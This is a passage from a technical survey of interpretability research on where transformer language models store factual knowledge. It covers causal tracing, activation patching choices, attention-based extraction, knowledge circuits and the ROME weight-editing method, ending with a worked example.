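These results can be confusing because "natural indirect effect" is used in two ways. Pearl's natural indirect effect corresponds to restoring, while corrupting measures the total effect minus the natural direct effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use "natural indirect effect" for corrupting and "pure indirect effect" for restoring. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Greenland defined the pure direct effect in 1992, and Pearl later renamed it "natural".

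### Why neither test observes the weights

Both tests change the model's activations but not its weights. Restoring one MLP layer's output at "le" means copying in a saved vector, so the layer's weights play no part in producing that output in the restored run. The result would be the same whether the layer had looked up the city itself or had only passed it on from an earlier layer. Corrupting the layer's output has the same limitation, because it also copies in a saved vector.

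Meng and colleagues treat storage in weights as a separate question and address it by rewriting an MLP matrix, as a later section describes. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, propose another way to test weights directly. They take two models with the same architecture, one with extra training for some ability, and copy the weights of one attention head or neuron from that model into the other. They keep the input fixed and measure how far the copied weights recover an internal state associated with the ability.

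In a test on instruction following, the weights that best recovered the state were mostly in early layers, while heads in the middle layers appeared to gather and route what the early layers supplied. An activation test could therefore give a middle-layer head a high score even if the ability came mainly from weights elsewhere.

Applying the method to the Space Needle would require two otherwise similar models, only one of which knows where the tower is. An experimenter could make such a pair by training a model on a new fact, but the result would show where that training stored the fact, and the original training might have stored it elsewhere.

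## What causal tracing found and how far it depends on the settings

### The average over 1,000 facts

Meng and colleagues ran causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, numbered from 0. Adding noise to the subject lowered the correct object's average probability over 1,000 prompts from 27.0% to 8.5%. They report this drop, the average total effect, as 18.6 percentage points. The table shows how much of the lost probability returned when they restored parts of the clean run. It lists each ten-layer window by its centre layer.

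| Restored | Position | Layer of largest effect | Indirect effect | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last subject token | 15 | 8.7 points | 47% |
| Ten MLP outputs | Last subject token | 17 | 6.6 points | 35% |
| Ten attention outputs | Last subject token | not given | 1.6 points | 9% |
| Ten attention outputs | Last prompt token | 32 | 8.0 points | 43% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because the same information can pass through several of these places in turn.

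Strong effects appear in the later layers at the end of the prompt, which is unsurprising, and in the middle layers at the last subject token, which was a new finding. In the Space Needle prompt, the second site would mean the state at "le" already carries much of what the model needs for "Seattle", although that state can't reflect the later words "is in the city of". MLP outputs have about four times the effect of attention outputs at this site, while attention matters more at the end of the prompt.

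An appendix reports that restoring the hidden state at layer 15 raises the probability to 15.0%. That would be an effect of only 6.5 points, which doesn't fit the paper's other results. The number is probably a copying mistake, because the appendix gives the same 15.0% for the MLP outputs, where it does fit.

The results also vary a lot around these averages. In a typical prompt, restoring the best window of MLP outputs for that prompt raises the probability to 23.6%, close to the clean value, but using the same location for every prompt raises it to at most 15.0%. Part of the gap is chance, since the highest of many noisy results tends to be an overestimate. The rest is probably because the effect peaks in different places for different facts, which a later section covers.

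Some facts don't fit the pattern. The decisive token is "Windows" for the maker of Windows Media Player and "Mitsubishi" for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric. GPT-2 XL's answer about where Madame de Montesson died depends mostly on "Madame", so it looks more like a guess from a French title than recall.

### Severing the MLP layers

When Meng and colleagues froze the MLP outputs at the last subject token, as the previous section described, hidden states in the lowest layers lost their effect on the answer. These states contain the subject's name, but the model needs its MLP layers to process the name before it can produce the answer. From around layer 18 up, freezing the MLP outputs made little difference, so the hidden state there must already contain most of what the rest of the model uses.

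This is better evidence for the MLP layers than the 6.6-point peak, because it shows that an early state's effect depends on MLP computation in later layers. It doesn't single out a layer, since the experiment freezes all of the MLP outputs at that token together.

From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed the localized factual association hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, each middle MLP layer takes an input that represents the subject and outputs properties of that subject that the model has memorised. These outputs accumulate from layer to layer, and attention in higher layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt. The hypothesis therefore locates a fact in the middle MLP layers, when the model processes the last subject token.

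They also conjecture that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. This fits the negligible effects of single MLP outputs. It also means that layer 17 may not be special, even though the average peaks there.

### Why BERT's knowledge neurons were in higher layers

Dai and colleagues found that BERT's knowledge neurons were mostly in the topmost layers. Niu and colleagues see this as contradicting the middle-layer result, and suggest that layers may be a poor way to explain where a model handles different kinds of information. But the two results come from experiments that used different models, measured different token positions and scored components differently, so both can be correct.

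The main reason is probably token position, since Dai and colleagues scored neurons only at the masked token. The closest equivalent in GPT-2 XL is the last token of the prompt, where causal tracing also finds its strong effects in later layers.

BERT's two-way attention is a less likely reason. When Niu and colleagues ran the knowledge neuron search for grammar on GPT-2 and Llama 2, which read only from left to right, most of the neurons were again in the last two layers. For singular subject-verb agreement, for example, they found five neurons in layers 10 and 11 of GPT-2's 12, and one in the last of Llama 2's 32 layers.

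The scoring method can change the result even when the model and prompts stay the same. Meng and colleagues computed integrated gradients for the hidden states and layer outputs of GPT-2 XL on prompts they had also traced. The high scores were scattered rather than concentrated at the last subject token or in the middle MLP layers. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because integrated gradients scored each layer output separately, while the traces of MLP and attention outputs restored ten layers at a time.

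### Noise or another subject

Meng and colleagues tested whether their results depended on the noise they used. Their standard noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. Noise with the same standard deviation as the embeddings barely lowered the answer's probability, leaving almost nothing to restore. Noise from a uniform distribution, or noise that matched the average and correlations of real embeddings, had smaller effects than the standard noise but still gave usable traces. The peak at the last subject token remained when they also added noise to the word after the subject, so it isn't just a result of that token being the last one with noise.

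All of these variants replace the subject with something the model never saw in training. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared adding noise with replacing the subject with another real one. They built 145 pairs of prompts, matched in token length, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". To trace "Paris", they ran the model on the Kinkakuji prompt and restored activations from the Eiffel Tower prompt. They also ran each pair with the roles reversed.

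With noise, restoring five adjacent MLP outputs at the last subject token of GPT-2 XL gave a clear peak around layer 16. With another subject, the peak hardly stood out. Across window sizes, the noise peak was two to five times as high, and the gap appeared whether they measured probability or used the alternative measure described below. GPT-2 large showed a similar difference. (The first three layers have large effects too, but Zhang and Nanda set these aside because the first MLP layer strongly affects GPT-2's output on any task.)

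Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal processing as well as removing information. Their evidence comes from a different task, in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads copy the name they attend to most, and on clean prompts they give "Mary" an average of 0.58 of their attention. When the researchers added noise to the second "John", the heads attended almost equally to "Mary" (0.26) and "John" (0.21). When they replaced that "John" with "Mary" instead, the heads switched to copying "John" but otherwise behaved normally. Restoring a group of earlier heads that guide the copying fully recovered the answer after the name swap, but recovered only about half of the effect after noise.

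This is good evidence that noise can disturb the model, but it doesn't explain the sharper peak for facts. Noise made restoration less effective on the names task but more effective for facts. Noise also didn't give sharper peaks on every task. When Zhang and Nanda traced addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, replacing the numbers gave peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did. The two methods gave nearly the same results for multiplication.

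Another possible explanation is that the two methods remove different information. Noise hides everything about the Eiffel Tower, including that it is a landmark, while a swap with Kinkakuji Temple hides only what distinguishes one landmark from another. MLP layers that identify the subject as a landmark could therefore add to the noise peak without storing its city. But if those layers only make every city more likely, they can't fully explain the gap, because it remained under the measure that compares "Paris" with "Kyoto", which would cancel that effect. Although the reason for the sharper peak is still unclear, the comparison shows that the height of the peak in GPT-2 XL is partly due to the noise.

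### Probability or logit difference

A logit is a word's score before the softmax. Zhang and Nanda compared the probability of the right answer with the logit difference:

$$LD = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Paris}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{Kyoto})$$

They divided each change in the logit difference by the total change, as in the fractional effect from the previous section.

The choice of measure changes which part of the subject's name looks important. For each combination of settings, they summed the effects of MLP outputs over all layers at the last subject token, then divided the total by the same sum for the tokens in the middle of the name.

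| How the subject was hidden | Ratio with probability | Ratio with logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Another subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the subject was corrupted with noise and the effect was measured by the logit difference, the tokens in the middle of the name had a larger total effect than the last one. So the choice of measure affects at least how strongly the results support the claim that MLP layers act at the last subject token. Replacing the subject instead of adding noise flattens the peak across layers but makes the last token stand out more from the rest of the name. In GPT-J, too, the last subject token stood out more when the effect was measured by probability than by the logit difference.

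Measuring effects in probability exaggerates the large ones when the starting probability is low. Suppose the corrupted run gives "Paris" a probability of 1%, and that the other words' logits stay fixed. Restoring one component raises the logit for "Paris" by 1, and restoring another raises it by 3. The probability rises to 2.7% in the first case and 16.9% in the second, gains of 1.7 and 15.9 percentage points. The second component's effect is three times as large in logits but more than nine times as large in probability.

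Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. If the corrupted run already gives "Paris" a probability close to zero, restoring such a component can hardly lower it further. On the names task, Zhang and Nanda missed one of two known harmful heads when they measured probability after a swap, but detected it with the logit difference. They recommend the logit difference for this reason, and because it doesn't change when a component raises the logits of both candidate answers equally.

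### Ten layers or one

The prominence of the MLP peak also depends on restoring several layers together. When Zhang and Nanda restored one MLP output at a time at the last subject token, they found at most a weak peak in the middle layers, whichever corruption method and measure they used.

Restoring a window of layers might raise the peak simply because it adds up several small effects. To check this, they summed the effects of restoring each layer separately and compared the total with the effect of restoring the layers together. With the settings that Meng and colleagues used (noise and probability), the joint peak was 1.40 times as high as the summed peak for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Across all the settings tested, the joint peak was typically at least 20% higher.

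They suggest two reasons. Restoring a whole window stops noised information from flowing through the MLP layers inside it, and several layers may also do something together that none can do alone. Meng and colleagues' hypothesis predicts the second, since in their account the outputs of many MLP layers accumulate. A strong joint effect is therefore compatible with their account but not with the idea that one layer holds the fact. Using a window of ten layers also makes the location less precise. The window centred on layer 17 covers layers 13 to 22, about a fifth of the network.

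Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing the subject where possible, measuring the logit difference, and trying single layers before windows of layers. Meng and colleagues used noise and probability, both of which make their result look stronger. Their use of windows is easier to defend, because restoring single layers had little effect.

### Early attention in other models

Meng and colleagues repeated their traces on GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large, GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. MLP layers had strong effects at the last subject token in all of them, although the layer where the effect peaked varied. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first layers also had a clear effect at that token. To explain this, the researchers suggested that attention weights might store more of the facts in these models, or that the models might have to gather the parts of a name within a layer or two because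 they have fewer layers overall.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), a follow-up by the same group, favours the second explanation for GPT-J. Early attention again has a strong effect in the trace, but freezing the attention outputs at the last subject token doesn't shift the curve of effects.

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) makes the widest comparison, covering 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The researchers traced 100 CounterFact facts that each model predicted correctly, using the same noise level as Meng and colleagues. In most GPT and LLaMA models, the effects at the last subject token were concentrated in fairly early MLP layers. In Qwen 2.5, the earliest attention layers also had large effects. The DeepSeek models were versions of Qwen and LLaMA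 that DeepSeek had trained further, and each resembled the model it came from.

Choe and colleagues' severing experiment seems to contradict their conclusion that Qwen stores many facts in its early attention layers. For each model, they took the layers where the effects were most concentrated, replaced either the attention or the MLP output with its noised version, and measured how much of the indirect effect disappeared.

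| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | −0.1% | 84% |

By this test, Qwen depends on its MLP layers about as much as LLaMA does. Choe and colleagues argue that severing underestimates attention because information can take another route around a blocked layer. In a third experiment, they therefore set the attention or MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero, five layers at a time, and counted how many of the model's top 50 predicted tokens were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Removing early attention sharply reduced this number in most Qwen models. The pattern didn't follow the families exactly, because LLaMA 3.2 3B also depended on early attention in this test and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek version of Qwen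 gave inconsistent results.

All three results would make sense if Qwen stored its facts in MLP layers and used early attention to prepare their input. Restoring an early attention output puts clean information about the name back into the noised run, which the MLP layers above can then use. Severing those MLP layers stops the recovery. Setting early attention to zero removes the MLP layers' usual input, so the related words disappear as well. The facts could still be stored in attention, but that isn't needed to explain the results.

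However, preparing the input must involve more than joining the parts of a name. Choe and colleagues repeated the restoration test with 100 single-token subjects, and early attention still had a stronger effect in Qwen than in GPT-type models. They also compared MLP layer size, the number and type of attention heads, and vocabulary size, but none of these accounted for the difference between the model families.

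### Traces for grammar

The two sites would have little to do with facts if they appeared whenever a model used an earlier word to predict a later one. Niu and colleagues tested this on grammar, using Meng and colleagues' settings. They added noise to the word that determines the grammatical form, such as "those", and traced the probability of a word that agrees with it, such as "horses".

For agreement between determiners and nouns, they didn't find the split between early MLP effects and late attention effects. The two sites were also less distinct for subject-verb agreement, and the order was roughly reversed, with MLP effects strongest in layers 30 to 35 and attention effects strongest at around layer 25. When they repeated the average over facts, the original split did appear, along with a weaker MLP effect at the end of the prompt. In some individual facts, MLP layers had clear effects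 at both sites.

Niu and colleagues conclude that the division of labour between MLP layers and attention is less stable than Meng and colleagues proposed. This is a fair criticism of the hypothesis as a description of every fact, but the difference between the results for facts and grammar also supports the hypothesis. Choosing a plural noun after "those" requires little knowledge about the word, so a lookup in the middle layers would serve little purpose. The objection would have been stronger if a trace had shown such a lookup for grammar.

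### Traces for recall, shortcuts and guesses

Factual prompts can be compared with each other in a similar way, because a model can reach an answer without recalling the fact. Saynova and colleagues traced GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2 on 1,000 prompts of each of four types. For recall, they used the strictly filtered facts from the section on cloze tests, and for shortcuts, the invented subjects from the same section. They counted an answer as a guess if it was about an obscure subject and of the right type, but the model gave it for only one wording. The fourth type was ordinary Wikipedia text with no fact to complete. They used noise, as Meng and colleagues did, but averaged fractional effects instead of raw ones.

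| Type of prediction | Where restoring MLP outputs mattered most in GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|
| Recall | Last subject token, middle layers |
| Shortcut | No single position stood out |
| Guess | Last prompt token, late layers |
| Ordinary text | Last prompt token, late layers |

The Llama 2 models gave nearly the same results. These results are some of the best support for Meng and colleagues' hypothesis, because the middle-layer peak appears clearly when the model probably recalls a fact and is absent when there is nothing to recall. They also make it less likely that noise alone creates the peak, since all four types had noise on the subject.

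Saynova and colleagues then mixed 330 recall prompts with 340 shortcuts and 330 guesses. The average trace again peaked at the last subject token in the middle layers, although two thirds of the prompts belonged to types that don't show that peak by themselves. An average trace can therefore look like recall even when most of the answers aren't recall. The same could be true of the original result, because by their count only about 40% of a widely used set of "known" CounterFact facts are plausible cases of recall in GPT-2 XL. They point out that the mixture doesn't prove the original average arose this way. But the average alone doesn't show how many facts follow the pattern.

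The differences were regular enough that a small neural network could identify the type of prediction from a prompt's trace. It was right for 73% to 78% of new examples, depending on the model, compared with 25% by chance.

The model's confidence may account for some of these differences. For their main results, Saynova and colleagues used the prompts of each type for which the model gave its answer the highest probability. When they used the lowest-probability prompts instead, the last prompt token became more important. They can't yet tell whether their filters let in some guesses or whether the model handles a fact differently when it gives the answer a low probability.

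## How the answer travels from the subject to the end of the prompt

Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL points to the middle MLP layers at the last subject token and to later attention layers at the end of the prompt, but it doesn't show what passes between them. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied that route and proposed that GPT models recall a fact in three steps:

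1. Early and middle MLP layers add many attributes of the subject to the hidden state at its last token.
2. Attention carries information about the relation to the final token of the prompt.
3. Attention at the final token extracts the attribute that fits the relation from the subject's hidden state.

They tested this on CounterFact prompts that the models completed correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J. The GPT-2 XL prompts appear to be the set that Saynova and colleagues later examined, so the averages below probably include some prompts that the model answered using shortcuts or guesses.

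### Blocking attention to the subject and the relation

An attention head gives each token up to the current one a score $s_j$. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the head copies information from the tokens in proportion to those weights. Attention knockout adds minus infinity to the scores of chosen tokens:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j + M_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k + M_k}}, \qquad M_j = -\infty \text{ for blocked tokens and } 0 \text{ for the rest}$$

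A blocked token's attention weight becomes zero, so no information passes from it to the final token at that layer. Geva and colleagues blocked tokens in nine adjacent layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

Blocking information from the subject's tokens to the final token in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The final token therefore seems to receive information about the relation before information about the subject. When only one of the subject's tokens was left unblocked, the prediction usually stayed the same if that token was the subject's last. Otherwise, the answer's probability typically fell by 50% to 100%.

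Part of these effects is unrelated to the fact, because blocking the first token of a prompt does a lot of damage in GPT models whatever that token is, and in many prompts it belongs to the subject. When the final token could still attend to the first one, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40% instead of 60%, though the order of the two peaks stayed the same. Knockout can also miss information that moved in an earlier layer from the subject to another word and reached the end from there.

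In newer models, too, information about the relation is present at the end of the prompt. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained linear probes to tell five relations apart, using the outputs of attention heads just before the model produced the object. In four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, the probes were right about 90% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Using only what the heads had copied from the subject's last token, they were right about 65% of the time. Probes can't show that the model uses this information, but the result fits the second step.

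### What the subject's hidden state contains

To see what a hidden state contains, Geva and colleagues projected it onto the vocabulary. This produces a ranking of words, as it did for the output weights of single neurons in the earlier work. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top words for "Iron Man" include "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, they include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

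The attributes rate is the share of the 50 top-ranked tokens that also appear in a set of tokens related to the subject. Each set comes from Wikipedia paragraphs that mention the subject, with common words and word fragments removed, which leaves about 1,150 tokens per subject for GPT-2 XL. At the last subject token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%, far above the rate at other positions. The average of the subject's input embeddings scored only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J, so most of the related words must come from later processing.

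The measure is generous because it counts any word that appears near the subject in Wikipedia, whether or not the word expresses a fact about the subject. The projection is also less accurate in early layers, so some of the rise may occur only because the states become easier to read.

To find the source of the related words, Geva and colleagues set the outputs of ten consecutive MLP or attention layers at the last subject token to zero. Removing early MLP layers lowered the attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88%, while removing attention layers lowered it by less than 30%. (As the previous section described, Choe and colleagues found a larger role for early attention in most Qwen models.)

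They also looked at individual neurons that contributed strongly to these MLP outputs. For the composer Leonard Bernstein, a neuron in layer 4 favoured "violin", "opera" and "composer". For the hockey player Brett Hull, another layer 4 neuron favoured "League", "hockey" and "NHL". These hand-picked examples look more like topics than single facts, since the same words would suit many other musicians or players.

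Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, measured how much of this processing a single answer requires. They used 2,000 CounterFact prompts each for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and froze the subject's hidden states after a chosen layer. On average, the model could still answer if they froze the states after layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama or layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen. They then searched for layers to skip, and gave the skipped layers hidden states from a different subject. The shortest paths they found averaged 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the embeddings as one step.

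A single layer was therefore almost never enough. Qwen's paths skipped at least one layer 79% of the time, compared with 33% for Llama's, so "non-contiguous" describes Qwen better. In about 80% of cases, the researchers also found a longer path through deeper layers that gave the same answer, though the model may never use those paths in an ordinary run. Each step in a path is a whole layer, including its attention, so the result doesn't show how much the MLPs contribute.

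### How attention extracts one attribute

A GPT model processes "The Space Needle" before the words that specify the relation, so the MLP layers at the end of the subject can supply both the tower's city and its architect, but can't use the relation to select between them. The model has to select the requested one later in its computation.

Geva and colleagues projected each attention layer's output at the final token onto the vocabulary. They counted an extraction when the top word was the model's eventual answer. The table shows how many prompts had an extraction in at least one layer.

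| Output at the final token | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Attention, with the subject's tokens blocked | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Attention, with all other tokens blocked | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| MLP | 31.3% | 41.0% |

In GPT-2 XL, the word that attention extracted had an average rank of about 1,000 in the subject's own hidden state, so attention doesn't just copy the subject's most prominent attribute. Extraction also depended on the earlier processing of the subject. When attention read the subject's hidden states from early layers instead, the extraction rate fell by up to half.

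A theoretical example shows how this selection could work. In a construction from *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), the subject's hidden state holds the answer to each relation in a separate block of coordinates. There is one attention head per relation, which reads the subject only when the prompt contains that relation and then copies the matching block. In another version, attention copies everything and an MLP layer selects the answer, so the selection doesn't have to happen in attention. (Query localization, discussed earlier, is about a different kind of selection, in which attention determines which knowledge neurons become active.)

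The heads' own weights may also hold facts. A head's output is

$$\sum_j \alpha_j\, W_{VO}\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the hidden state at token $j$ and the matrix $W_{VO}$ is fixed. Geva and colleagues applied this matrix to the embeddings of the subject's tokens and projected the result onto the vocabulary. In 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, they found a head that placed the right answer among the top ten words for one of those tokens. In GPT-2 XL, these cases involved 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45.

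Some of these mappings reflect facts, such as "iPod" to "Apple". Others resemble the guesses from names that inflate cloze test scores. For the theologian Philippus van Limborch, a head maps "van" to "Amsterdam", as it would for anyone with "van" in their name. The calculation is also approximate, because in a real run the head receives the processed hidden state instead of the word's embedding.

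Attention weights can hold facts in principle. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that a one-layer model with no MLP can recall facts. In that model, one head adds every attribute of the requested type, and another filters out those that don't belong to the subject.

Recalling a fact may therefore depend on two sets of weights. The MLP layers link the Space Needle to an internal code for Seattle, and an attention head turns that code into the word "Seattle". If the head does this for every subject in Seattle, it is like neuron B in the toy network from the first section. But a head that itself maps "iPod" to "Apple" is like neuron A, and the fact is then at least partly in attention.

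### Additive recall

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that extraction is less selective than in the three-step account. They studied Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, using 106 handwritten prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of".

Their method, direct logit attribution, works because the final hidden state is a sum of the outputs of the model's components. Since the step from that state to the word scores is nearly linear, they could calculate how much each component adds to the score of "Italy". They also split each head's contribution by the token it came from. They called a head a subject head if the subject's tokens contributed more than ten times as much as the relation's, a relation head if the reverse was true, and a mixed head otherwise.

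| Component | Words it favours | Share of the right answer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | Attributes of the subject | 18% |
| Relation heads | Many answers of the right type | 24% |
| Mixed heads | Both | 27% |
| MLP layers at the final token | Many answers of the right type | 30% |

The shares leave out several components that lower the score. The output of subject heads often doesn't depend on the question. For example, one of them still raises the score of "basketball" when the question is which country Michael Jordan is from. Relation heads favour much the same list of countries or sports for every subject.

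The right answer scores highest because both subject heads and relation heads raise its score. Suppose that subject heads add 3 to the scores of "Italy" and "Rome", and relation heads add 3 to "Italy" and "Spain" (invented numbers). Either group alone would leave "Italy" tied with another word. Together they give "Italy" 6 and the other two 3 each, which makes "Italy" about 20 times as probable as either of them.

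Experiments that silence components show that an answer can depend heavily on relation heads, even though these have almost no information about the subject. Chughtai and colleagues removed the direct contributions of relation heads and subject heads to the word scores, one group at a time, and measured the rise in the model's loss, which is higher when the right answer is less probable. For prompts about which country a landmark is in, removing the relation heads raised the loss by 710%, and removing the subject heads raised it by 250%. Removing the relation heads had the larger effect in six of the eight relations reported.

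The result also shows a drawback of the logit difference, which Zhang and Nanda recommend as a metric for tracing. It cancels most of the relation heads' effect. This helps researchers find what is specific to the subject, but it hides part of how the model produces the answer.

The boundaries between the groups are somewhat arbitrary, and they blur in larger models. In Pythia-6.9b, a head that attended mainly to the relation's words still favoured basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham. When the researchers blocked those words from attending to the subject, the head favoured the same sports for every player. Information about the player's sport had therefore reached the head through the relation's words, and blocking only the final token's attention to the subject would miss this route.

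*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) found another additive pattern in how four open models recall facts that change over time. In most prompts, the year affects the answer both through the subject's hidden state and through a direct route to the final token, and the two effects add together.

### Knowledge circuits

In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for all the components behind an answer at once. They treated GPT-2 Medium as a graph whose nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLP layers and the output. Each edge is one node's contribution to another node's input. They removed each edge in turn and left it out if the log probability of the right answer fell by less than a set threshold. The remaining graph is the knowledge circuit.

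Researchers built one circuit for each of 14 kinds of knowledge and ran each circuit without the rest of the model. The circuits contained less than 10% of the model's original graph. On the examples used to build them, the right answer was among the top ten words 73% of the time, compared with 98% for the full model. On new examples, the circuits scored 47% and the full model 44%, while random circuits of the same size scored zero.

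The model and the circuit have similar average scores on new examples, but their scores on individual relations can differ widely. For the language of a country, the full model scored 16% and the circuit 75%. For the colour inside a fruit, the model scored 93% and the circuit 13%. Yao and colleagues suggest that circuits can do better because they leave out noise from other components. But a circuit that scores so differently from the model is not a faithful copy of it. Additive recall could also explain the high scores, since a circuit that favours common languages will often have the right one in its top ten without using any information about the country. Comparisons with random circuits don't rule this out, because deleting over 90% of the edges at random would probably break almost any behaviour.

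Their traces of single prompts are more informative. For "The official language of France is", one head carried information from "France" to the final token, and its output already favoured "French". Another head responded to the relation and favoured "language". Both fed into MLP layer 17, after which "French" was the top word.

Yao and colleagues contrast this with the late extraction in the three-step account, because "French" had been rising gradually since the early layers. But the difference in location is small. Layer 17 of 24 is about 70% of the way through GPT-2 Medium, well within the range where Geva and colleagues found most of their fact-holding heads in GPT-2 XL. The larger difference is that an MLP layer at the final token seems to help choose the answer.

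In another prompt, the model wrongly gave "Malaysian" as the name of Malaysia's currency. Both "Ringgit" and "Malaysian" had been gaining before layer 15, and then an attention head extracted "Malaysian". A wrong answer therefore doesn't always mean the weights lack the right one.

### The last MLP layer

Balogh's *Darkness Visible* argues that the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small adjusts predictions rather than retrieving facts. Much of the evidence concerns seven neurons that are active on most tokens. The layer raised the average probability of the correct next token by 18.7 percentage points when none of these neurons was active, and lowered it by 2.0 points when all seven were. On average, the layer helped when up to four were active and did slight harm when five or more were.

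Balogh tested for stored facts using 160 prompts in 15 categories. For each prompt, Balogh excluded 27 neurons that seem to organise these adjustments, summed the outputs of the other 3,040 or so, and checked where the right answer ranked. The right answer was in the top ten for 18 prompts, or 11%. Its median rank was about 1,900 (the paper gives both 1,905 and 1,858) in a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens.

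Most of the successes were completions with few sensible alternatives, such as "second" after "300,000 km per". None of the 15 capitals reached the top ten, and their median rank was 14,960. For one prompt about France, "Paris" ranked fifth in the full model but 6,092nd using these neurons alone, so its high rank in the full model must come mostly from other parts of the model.

This is good evidence that the last layer can't produce a capital on its own. But the components' outputs are added together, so the last layer could still contribute by scoring "Paris" above other capitals, even if it scores thousands of unrelated words higher. Comparing the scores it gives "Paris" and "Berlin" on prompts about France and Germany would test this. Still, Balogh's result agrees with that of Chughtai and colleagues, who found that MLP layers at the final token favour a type of answer without singling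 out the right one.

Neither result rules out storage in the middle layers. No attention layer comes after the last MLP layer, so what that MLP layer adds at the subject's last token cannot reach the end of the prompt. Even if that layer's weights held thousands of facts, the lookup at the subject, which is the first step of the three-step account, would have to happen in an earlier layer.

Balogh accepts that middle MLP layers can promote the right answer while a prediction is still forming. Balogh found no comparable group of adjusting neurons in the other 11 layers, and concludes that knowledge reaches the final token through attention. The knowledge could still be stored in the MLP layers, because attention may be carrying what earlier MLP layers added at the subject.

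## Rewriting a fact in the weights as a test of storage

Causal tracing changes activations, so it can't show which weights hold a fact. Meng and colleagues therefore followed it with an experiment that edited the weights. If one MLP matrix links the Eiffel Tower to Paris, the right change to that matrix should make the model place the tower in Rome, even when the prompt is reworded. The model should still place the Louvre in Paris. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), makes such a change to $W_{proj}$ in one middle layer.

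### The matrix as a linear associative memory

A linear associative memory is a matrix $W$ that turns key vectors into value vectors. Kohonen and Anderson both described the idea in 1972. If the keys are the columns of a matrix $K$ and the matching values are the columns of $V$, a perfect memory satisfies $WK = V$. A matrix usually can't fit a large number of pairs exactly, so the aim is $WK \approx V$ with the smallest sum of squared errors.

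For ROME, the key is the MLP's whole middle vector, not one neuron's input weights, and the value is the layer's output.

To store a new pair $(k, v)$, ROME needs a matrix $W'$ that gives exactly $W'k = v$ and keeps the errors on the old pairs as small as possible. The derivation assumes that training left $W$ at the least-squares optimum for the old pairs, which means

$$WKK^\top = VK^\top$$

The new requirement adds a term with a vector of Lagrange multipliers, $\Lambda$:

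$$W'KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k^\top$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing $C$ for $KK^\top$ gives $(W' - W)\,C = \Lambda k^\top$, and therefore

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v - Wk}{k^\top C^{-1} k}$$

$\Lambda$ follows from $W'k = v$. Its numerator is the difference between the desired output and the layer's current output.

The change has rank one, so it can only move the layer's output along the direction of $\Lambda$. But it adds some multiple of $\Lambda$ to the output weights of nearly every neuron in the layer, so a successful edit is not evidence that a few neurons hold the fact.

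Nobody knows the old keys and values, but the formula needs only $C$, which describes how large the old keys tend to be along each direction. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 middle vectors that the model produced on Wikipedia text.

### A worked example

Let $W$ be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so that the output equals the input. Let $C = \mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$, so the old keys have four times as much squared length along the first axis as along the second. The new pair is $k = (1, 1)$ and $v = (2, 0)$.

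The current output is $Wk = (1, 1)$, so the gap is $(1, -1)$. Then $C^{-1}k = (0.25, 1)$ and $k^\top C^{-1}k = 1.25$, which gives $\Lambda = (0.8, -0.8)$. The change to the matrix is

$$\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.8 \\ -0.2 & -0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$
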